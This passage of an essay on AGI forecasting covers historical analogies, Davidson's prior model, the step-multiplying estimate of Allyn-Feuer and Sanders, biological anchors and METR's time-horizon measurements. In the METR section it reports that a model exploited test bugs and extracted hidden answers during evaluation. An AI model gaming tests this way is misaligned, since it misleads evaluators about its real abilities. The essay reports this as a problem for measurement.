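Zoellner's funding premise has reversed. Fusion companies have raised $14.2 billion since 2021, according to *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October, and much of it was for AI data centres. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Apollo cost about $25 billion, or roughly $250 billion today. The four companies' planned spending for 2026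 is therefore up to about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project and three times the cost of Apollo in today's money.

The comparison somewhat overstates spending on AGI, because Amazon's spending includes warehouses and many of the data centres serve people who use existing products. Money can buy larger training runs almost at once, but if AGI needs a new idea, ten times the budget won't necessarily produce it ten times sooner.

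The other two premises still partly hold, since AI has no accepted theory and most researchers surveyed in 2025 doubted that scaling would be enough. Yet AI has moved much faster than fusion since 2021, despite its weaker scientific foundations. Zoellner could still be right that fusion will come first, for example if a start-up sells fusion power in the 2030s and AGI arrives around 2050, the median year given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Even then, the argument would be wrong, because something other than a shortage of money would have slowed AI.

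### Fission and flight: pessimism just before success

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who go on to build them. His main examples are nuclear fission and powered flight.

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the method physicists used at the time, which was to split nuclei by firing particles at them. Most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and thought of a different method. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, each of those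 could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would keep itself going.

Szilard patented the chain reaction but did not know which element would produce it, and he searched for years without finding one. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that the patent was no longer worth maintaining. The same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two.

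Progress was then very fast. Experiments in 1939 showed that each split released more than one neutron. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

A chain reaction has a sharp threshold, which helps explain the surprise. Let *k* be the average number of new splits that each split causes. After *m* rounds, one split has become *k*^*m*. With *k* at 0.9, a thousand splits dwindle to about five after 50 rounds. With *k* at 1.1, they grow to more than 100,000. To an outsider, a pile of uranium just below the threshold looks like a failure. But Fermi's team could measure *k* in small test piles, and watched it rise from 0.87 in 1941 to above 1 in the summer of 1942 (these values are for a pile of unlimited size). This gave them good reason to expect success months in advance, while almost everyone else knew nothing about the project.

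The Wright brothers had no such number. In 1901 their new glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables, and Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wings and corrected the figures. Their 1902 glider could turn under control, and on 17 December 1903 they flew a powered machine four times, with the longest flight lasting 59 seconds.

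The better-funded competitor lost the race to powered flight. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department, while the Wrights spent about $1,000. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew.

Yudkowsky thinks that "fifty years" usually means the speaker can't see how to do the thing, which feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two. Rutherford illustrates the related mistake of judging a future task by how laborious it is with today's tools. Yudkowsky adds that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, so anyone outside the leading project will see it coming even later.

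These anecdotes are less reliable than they look. Wilbur's remark comes from a 1908 speech, after his success had made it a good story. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when asked what that meant, said ten per cent. Giving something a 10% chance isn't predicting that it is decades away, and Fermi was soon doing experiments to find out. Yudkowsky also reports a later remark by Fermi that fission power would be fifty years off if it was possible at all, but admits he has lost the citation.

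Yudkowsky does not conclude that AGI is near, and points out that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was. The examples are meant to show that an expert's feeling of remoteness carries little information. How little depends on how often experts have that feeling in each situation. Suppose they call a technology "decades away" 95% of the time when it is, and 60% of the time when it is only five years away. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then put the chance of a long wait at

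0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%.

With those figures, the experts' pessimism would be weak evidence. But nobody has measured the 60%, and two famous mistakes aren't enough to estimate it. A fair estimate would need a list of technologies that arrived and what experts had said about each five years earlier, including the unremarkable cases in which they were right.

### Apollo and the steam engine

People who want governments to speed up AI often call for an Apollo programme. In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. The United States had made only one human spaceflight, which lasted 15 minutes and had taken place three weeks earlier. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, just over eight years after the speech.

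NASA's engineers had a great deal to invent, including a lander and a way for two spacecraft to meet in orbit around the Moon. But they could calculate what those inventions had to do. The laws of motion were nearly three centuries old, and the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the rocket equation in 1903:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

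A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second must start with *e*³, or about 20, times its final mass to gain 9 kilometres per second, so 95% of its starting mass has to be fuel. This is why engineers build rockets in stages and drop the empty ones, and why NASA decided in 1962 to leave the heavy return ship in lunar orbit and land only a small craft. But nobody can use AI's scaling laws to list the parts of an AGI and specify what each must do. Apollo is a good precedent for projects whose remaining tasks engineers can list, which they can't yet do for AGI.

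The steam engine has the opposite history. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work heat can do in 1824, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Carnot's reasoning leads to a maximum efficiency of

1 − (temperature of the cold part / temperature of the hot part),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, this comes to about 19%. Newcomen's engine managed less than 1%, so a theorist could have told its owners that great improvements were possible. Instead, it took until the 1760s for James Watt to find the biggest one, a separate chamber for condensing the steam.

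Newcomen had some science to work from. Experimenters had shown in the 1640s and 1650s that air has pressure, and in 1690 Denis Papin built a small cylinder in which condensing steam let that pressure push down a piston. The steam engine is therefore a precedent for building something useful with an incomplete theory, but not with no theory at all. Language models fit that precedent reasonably well. The fifty-odd years between Newcomen and Watt also show that a machine can go on sale and then improve slowly.

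### Two forecasts from one table

| Project | Known at the start | Missing at the start | Easy to recognise success? | Years to a working system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Air pressure; Papin's model | Full-size, self-repeating engine; theory of heat | Yes, it pumped out the mine | 22 (1690–1712) |
| Powered flight | Fixed wings; gliding | Control, accurate lift data, a light engine | Yes | 4 (1899–1903) |
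| Fission reactor | Uranium splits | Proof of spare neutrons; pure materials | Yes, the reaction sustains itself | 4 (1938–1942) |
| Atomic bomb | Uranium splits | Enough bomb material; a way to detonate it | Yes | 7 (1938–1945) |
| Moon landing | Rocketry; laws of motion | Larger rocket, lander, meeting in orbit | Yes | 8 (1961–1969) |
| Fusion power station | Fusion reactions; basic physics | Stable plasma; durable materials; net electricity | Partly, since there are several thresholds | 75 and counting (since 1951) |

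The table can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading. A fission reactor followed the key discovery by four years, but fusion has taken more than seventy years and still isn't finished.

The start date matters as much as the choice of case. The Wrights took four years, counting from 1899, when Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian for information. But George Cayley had sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, and counting from his sketch gives 104 years. Szilard's idea came nine years before the first reactor. The count for fusion starts in 1951, when Lyman Spitzer proposed a research programme at Princeton, though physicists had fused nuclei in the laboratory in the 1930s.

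If the key discovery for AGI was the transformer in 2017, the reactor's interval gives AGI in 2021, the bomb's in 2024 and Apollo's in 2025, and all three dates have passed. The steam engine's interval gives 2039, and fusion's gives some time after 2092. Starting instead from the reasoning models of 2024 makes every date seven years later, so the reactor's interval gives 2028. If the key discovery is still to come, none of these intervals has begun. A pessimist could cite AI's own history instead of fusion's, because AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and seventy years later has not produced AGI.

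### When a comparison supports a forecast

A shared feature matters only if it caused the speed or delay in the earlier case. Zoellner's argument relies on knowledge of the physical laws, but the table lists those laws as known for both the Moon landing, which took eight years, and the fusion power station, which is still unfinished. Work on flight and the steam engine started with much less theory and finished long before work on fusion will. The six cases show that theory doesn't determine the schedule, though they are too few to show that it makes no difference.

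The time each attempt takes probably explains more about why some technologies progress faster than others. The Wrights could test a new wing in minutes. ITER's builders will have spent 24 years on one design before its research programme begins, and if that research reveals a fundamental flaw, the next attempt could take as long. AI developers can train a small model in days and a large one in months, so they learn from mistakes at a pace closer to the Wrights'. This is a good reason to expect AI to progress faster than fusion has, but it applies less to abilities that take long trials to check, such as driving safely or doing a job well for several years.

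Useful early products also help fund a technology's development. Mine owners bought Newcomen's inefficient steam engine because coal was cheap at a mine, and their money paid for more engines and engineers. A fusion reactor that uses more electricity than it makes has no customers, so governments and investors have to fund all of its development. Language models are like the steam engine in this respect, since people pay for systems that fall far short of AGI. But the comparison is limited because customers may not pay for the lasting memory or open-ended learning that AGI needs.

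How easily people can recognise success affects timelines less. Apollo's fixed target helped its managers decide what to leave out, and Armstrong's landing clearly met it. People will probably argue about whether a given system is AGI, which could delay agreement by years without delaying the system's development.

Fission raises the possibility of a hidden threshold, where a small improvement suddenly makes everything work. Byrnes expects something like this once somebody finds a better learning algorithm. Current AI has mostly improved more gradually, and its developers have no equivalent of *k* for measuring how close they are. Fission is therefore a reason to assign some probability to a sudden arrival, but it isn't a basis for estimating how much.

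Choosing historical cases by their outcomes can make a comparison misleading, even when the feature being compared matches well. Advocates of a large AI programme cite Apollo because it worked. But NASA missed the deadline President Reagan set in 1984 to build a permanently crewed space station within a decade, and the first long-term crew did not move into the International Space Station until 2000. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government-funded national AI programme that began in 1982 with a ten-year plan, ended without producing the reasoning computers it had promised.

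Writing the rule for including a case before looking at the outcomes guards against selecting only successes. "Large government technology projects with a stated deadline" would include Apollo, the space station and Fifth Generation. "Technologies that experts called impossible" would include flight, but also perpetual motion, which is impossible. A list made this way can supply the success rate that a probability model needs, which a list of famous breakthroughs can't do because it leaves out the failures.

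In early 1961 such a list would have included an American aircraft powered by a nuclear reactor. Its engineers understood fission, reactors and flight, and they had spent about 15 years and $1 billion on it. Kennedy cancelled the project in March, two months before asking Congress to commit to a Moon landing.

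## Probability models built from past projects and required steps

Two models turn judgements about past projects and required steps into a probability of AGI by a given year. One starts from how often ambitious research succeeds and lowers the estimate with each year that passes without AGI. The other lists the steps required for AGI and multiplies their probabilities. Both give low probabilities, but the first leaves out everything AI has achieved so far, and the second depends heavily on how the forecaster divides the problem into steps.

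### A starting chance, lowered by failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

In the simplest version of the model, every year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Let *p* be the chance that the first year succeeds. Each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, so after *n* failed years the chance for the next year falls to 1/(1/*p* + *n*). If *p* is 1/300, for example, the chance after 70 failures is 1 in 370. It is 1 in 371 for the year after that, and so on. The chance that the next ten years all fail is

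369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379,

because everything in between cancels. That leaves a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of success. In general, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

The 70 years from 1956 to 2026 affect an optimist much more than a pessimist:

| Starting yearly chance | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
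|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/50 | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| 1/2 | 90.9% | 12.3% |

The last row is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for situations where we know nothing. Davidson rejects it for AGI because it implies that people in 1956 should have been 91% sure that AGI would arrive within ten years.

Seventy years of failure is therefore a poor reason for thinking that AGI has only a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten. To get a figure that low, a forecaster has to start with a yearly chance of about 1/1,000, which means expecting that AGI would probably take many centuries. The formula also caps the chance for the next ten years at 10/80, or 12.5%, however high *p* is. Anyone who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2036 must be relying on evidence that this version of the model leaves out.

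### Where the starting chance comes from

Davidson estimated *p* from four reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases.

| Reference class | Evidence | Starting yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | A high chance for each would imply an unrealistic number of breakthroughs per decade | Below 1/100 |
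| Developments that transform work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson gives the most weight to the first class, but all eleven of its examples are successes. To allow for this, Davidson chose a cautious figure of 1/300, which gives a field only a 25% chance of reaching its goal within 100 years. The conjectures have the best data, although they resemble AGI least. Davidson settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all four arguments fairly weak.

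A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to the model, called the model useless because there was never a clear "first trial" of AGI to which anyone could give a sensible probability. The lack of a clear first trial matters little if a forecaster begins with the chance of success over a century and works backwards to *p*, because the result is then almost the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year. It is still hard to choose a sensible probability, since the chance over a century is also a guess.

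### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one trial. Judging by published papers, AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Each year of AI research therefore contained about 2.5 times as many trials as a typical year. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 160, the 16 years from then to 2036 count as about 40, and a starting chance of 1/300 gives

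40 / (299 + 160 + 40) = 8%.

The calendar version gives 4%. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, which raised the estimate again.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

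In the version that gives 15%, Davidson gave half the weight to models that start counting failures much later than 1956. These models count fewer failures, which accounts for part of the rise independently of computing power.

To combine the versions, Davidson gave each a starting weight and then reduced the weight of those that had assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. If starting chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 get equal weight in 1956, their weights by 2020 are 7%, 36% and 56%. Davidson's central estimate, which also includes a 10% starting weight on AGI being impossible, is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

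Davidson also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did, the central estimate for 2036 should fall to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would be left. That figure relies on forecasts from 2021, and spending on AI has grown faster than the most cautious of them, in which the largest training run reached $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Faster growth in spending means more failed trials so far but possibly also more trials to come, so it could raise or lower the estimate.

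### Progress and stagnation look the same

The only evidence the calendar version uses about AI itself is that AGI hasn't been built yet. It would therefore give the same forecast for two imaginary research fields that both began in 1956, even if one had made far more progress. In one, the best program still can't play a decent game of draughts. In the other, AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and finishes software tasks that take a skilled person a day. Both have gone 70 years without producing AGI, so the model gives each a 2.6% chance of producing it in the next ten. Counting researchers or computing power would distinguish the fields by their effort, but not by their results.

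The model also predicts a later date for AGI with each year that passes without it. After *n* failures, the median wait is 1/*p* − 1 + *n* years, so each further failure adds a year. With *p* at 1/50, the median wait is 119 years in 2026, or until 2145. A year later it will be 120 years, or until 2147. It would be strange to move the date back two years after a year in which AI improved a great deal.

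Davidson accepts that some people will regard the evidence his model leaves out as the most important kind, and offers the result as a starting point for them to adjust. Suppose a forecaster thinks recent progress is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by ten raises the probability from 2.6% to about 21%. Nobody has measured that factor, and a factor of three would give only about 7%. Most of the disagreement about timelines is about this adjustment, so the model can't settle it.

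The model also makes AGI most likely in the first year, which is unrealistic. Davidson addressed this by splitting AGI into several independent parts, all of which researchers must complete. This makes early success very unlikely, but it raised the calendar estimate for 2036, from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100.

The estimate rose because Davidson kept the chance of AGI within the first century at about 25%, so making early success less likely made later success more likely. The model also assumes only that at least one part is still missing, so the others may be finished. A forecaster who instead gives each missing part its own probability, with no fixed total, can get a very different answer.

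### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took that second approach in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time, and both expected AI to change the world eventually.

The forecast is about whether AI will be doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. An AGI that wrote best-selling books and important scientific papers would not count if it was too expensive to replace most workers. Second Thoughts points out that this is a forecast of when a factory could order a thousand affordable robot workers, not of when the first AGI will exist in a laboratory.

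Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
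| Regulation doesn't cause too much delay | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause too much delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't cause too much delay | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't cause too much delay | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't cause too much delay | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The cost step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. An AI that needed as many would have cost roughly $1 million an hour to run in 2023, so the cost had to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expected better chips to cut it by a factor of about 100 at most. The rest of the reduction would have to come from AI that needed much less computation than a brain, which they thought possible but unlikely.

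The 40% for learning is based on how long people take to master a job. An apprentice chef improves by baking a soufflé, tasting it and changing the recipe, and a faster computer doesn't shorten the baking time. If AGI had to learn complex jobs this way, a system invented shortly before 2043 might not be fully trained until 2073. Many copies could practise at once and share what they learned, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that this would work quickly enough for every job.

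### The dispute over multiplying

Multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. The overall probability is 0.6% if every step has a 60% chance, 11% if each has 80%, and 35% if each has 90%. People who feel unsure about a step tend to choose a middling number, so a longer list of steps tends to produce a lower overall probability. To keep the result unchanged when splitting a 60% step into two equally likely ones, a forecaster has to give each about 77%, which few people would do by instinct.

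Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge the problem and reply that the same list gives 41% for 2100. This shows that the method can produce a high number when the inputs are high, but not that the inputs for 2043 are right. Small errors across ten inputs can change the result a great deal.

Another common objection is that the steps are correlated. Cheap AGI would make people want more chips, for example, so success at one step makes the next more likely. Multiplying is still correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. Trump won. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so his chance at the sixth should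 be higher than 50%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this example themselves and say they avoided the mistake. Their 46% for chips and power, for instance, would be much lower if they hadn't assumed cheap AGI. They were less successful with war. Much of that risk comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. One critic pointed out that if the world has already expanded chip production enormously, as the fifth step requires, it should depend less on Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that 70% might be too low.

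Progress on some steps can also make up for a lack of progress on others, since better algorithms need fewer chips. By analogy, a student has about a 50% chance of scoring above average across five exams taken together, because a good result in one can make up for a bad result in another. The chance falls to 1 in 32 if the student has to score above average in every exam. The cost step does allow for trade-offs between algorithms and hardware, but AGI has to complete most of the other steps separately.

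The list is also one-sided, because it includes events that could delay AGI, such as war and depression, but has no separate entries for events that could speed it up. The same critic suggested three: an international race, an investment boom, and an expensive early AGI that helps researchers solve the remaining problems. If each had a 5% chance of bringing AGI about by the deadline when it would otherwise be late, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to more than 14%. At 1% each, it would be above 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already argued that their steps were general enough to cover most routes to AGI, but Sanders later conceded that giving these events their own probabilities would be reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

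Multiplying the probabilities of each step can still work well. Online shops use this method to predict how many visitors will view a product, put it in the basket and pay, because they have measured how often people complete each step. Nobody has measured equivalent rates for the steps required to build AGI.

### The steps in late 2026

The first three steps look much more likely than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 60% for algorithms partly on slow progress in four easier tasks: walking, driving, reading medical scans, and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. Driverless taxis now serve several American cities. AI agents complete long software tasks at prices that individual programmers can afford, so that kind of work, at least, evidently costs far less than the $1 million an hour that the brain comparison suggested. Training on problems with checkable answers makes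 the learning step more likely too, although AI is still weak at learning on the job.

Heavy spending on data centres also makes the chip and power step more likely. There is less reason to raise the probability of the robot step, because no company yet sells a robot that reliably does housework. The risk of a disruptive war has fallen slightly, if only because less time remains. If the yearly risk hasn't changed, a 70% chance of avoiding a delay from war over 20 years becomes about 75% over the remaining 16.

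If the chances are now 85% for algorithms, 70% for learning, 50% for cost and 65% for chips and power, and the other steps are unchanged, the total rises from 0.4% to about 4%, though these figures are rough judgements. If the target is an AI that can do desk work and is on sale in small numbers, the robot and chip steps are unnecessary, and the total is about 11%. That is probably too low, because this easier target could be reached well before 2043, so the five sources of delay should matter less.

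### Multiplying or taking the weakest part

A readiness assessment also lists what a system needs, but the system's grade is the level of its least mature part. The nearest equivalent for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list would be to take its lowest probability, 16%, as the total. The total could be that high only if every other step were certain. Their numbers give a total forty times lower because the other steps are uncertain too.

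A readiness grade is less sensitive than a product of probabilities to the number of components listed, because splitting a component into smaller ones lowers the grade only if it reveals a less mature part. Unlike the product, though, the grade doesn't account for how many parts are immature. A system with one part at level 4 gets the same grade as a system with ten parts at level 4, even though the second will probably take longer to finish.

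Second Thoughts lists requirements that would suit a readiness assessment better, because an AI can meet each one to varying degrees. They include cost, quality, speed, reliability, physical ability and how much human help the system needs. How much each requirement matters depends on the job. For example, an AI that designs drugs doesn't need hands, and it could be worth running at $1,000 an hour. Progress on a single requirement can also take a long time. Chess programs reached a passable amateur level in the late 1960s but didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

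Half of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's steps would not appear in a readiness assessment, because regulation, deliberate pauses, wars, pandemics and depressions are not parts of the technology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding serious delay from all five at only 38%.

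## Measured trends and what extrapolating them assumes

Davidson's model uses no evidence about how quickly AI is improving. Other forecasters measure AI's progress, extend the curve, and find the date when it reaches a level that they think stands for AGI or something close to it. This method avoids the argument about scientific foundations, because forecasters can extend a curve without knowing what produces it. But it raises arguments about which level to choose and whether the curve will continue that far.

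### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it. Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra based the estimates on biology and called them biological anchors. If a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history did perhaps 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to figures in between, which came from estimates of how much training a brain-sized neural network would need.

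To get a date, Cotra projected the price of computing, the most anyone would spend on training, and the efficiency of algorithms. The result was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, which turned out to be much too slow. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls about 33,000-fold in ten years, compared with 16-fold if it halves every two and a half years. In 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from models based on computing are now in the 2030s.

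Better data on algorithms didn't resolve the problems with the anchors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used an estimate of the brain's computing power at least 100,000 times higher than Cotra's. At the low end, GPT-4 was not AGI even though its training probably took more than 10²⁴ calculations.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known curve today measures what AI can do instead of how much computing it uses. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures it:

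1. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
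4. The lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80% are the two time horizons.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which makes *b* about 0.8. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

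A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success can differ widely from one two-hour task to another. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

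Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
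| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 had almost twice Gemini's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%.

METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Its later fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview, which is about 15 doublings in just over seven years, or roughly one every six months.

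### Where the measurement breaks down

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The human times have problems too. METR leaves out failed attempts, and in its original study people ran out of time after eight hours. If three people would have needed 6, 9 and 12 hours for a task, only the 6-hour attempt would have counted, and the task would have looked shorter than it was. The NASA records have the same selection bias. But METR thinks its times are probably too long overall, because its contractors had to learn each project from scratch, while an employee would already know it.

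Cheating has become the most awkward problem in measuring time horizons. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden answers more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 18 months of progress at the recent rate.

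The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can score the results. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores fell substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the widespread use of the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The criticism is fair, though METR itself says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs.

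In November, METR tried to address several of these problems by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results match Epoch's earlier test of AI research ability.

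### From three hours to a working month

The 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which METR published in May 2026, is the longest in the data file and a reasonable place to start an extrapolation. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, reaching 167 hours takes

*d* × log₂(167 / 3.1) = 5.75 × *d* months.

That is 23 months if *d* is four and 40 months if *d* is seven. Other targets give other dates:

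| Target | Doublings from May 2026 | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month at 50% | 3.3 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working month at 80% | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year at 80% | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

Uncertainty in the starting point matters less than the doubling time. The 95% interval for the starting point of 3.1 hours runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. At four months per doubling, that range moves the date for a working month at 80% by about four months either way.

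The shape of the curve matters more for distant targets. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working month after 18 months and become infinite after 40 months. If each later doubling instead took 10% longer, the horizon would reach a working month after 29 months.

One argument for a faster-than-exponential curve is that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. When METR tested a curve that does reach infinity, using models released up to March 2025, it fitted worse than the ordinary exponential. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 because the fast trend came from companies rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its computing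 for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold by reallocating resources, but a company that already uses half can only double it. After that, this use can grow only as fast as the company's total computing.

So far, simple extrapolations have predicted slower progress than has occurred. When Cotra made forecasts in January 2026, the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra said those forecasts already felt much too conservative. Mythos Preview almost reached 20 hours by April.

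Even a one-month horizon would mean only that AI could usually finish a self-contained project that would take a new contractor a month, not that it could hold a job for a month. METR also doesn't count a collection of small tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas a long task might be debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals another fault.

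### The AI Futures Model

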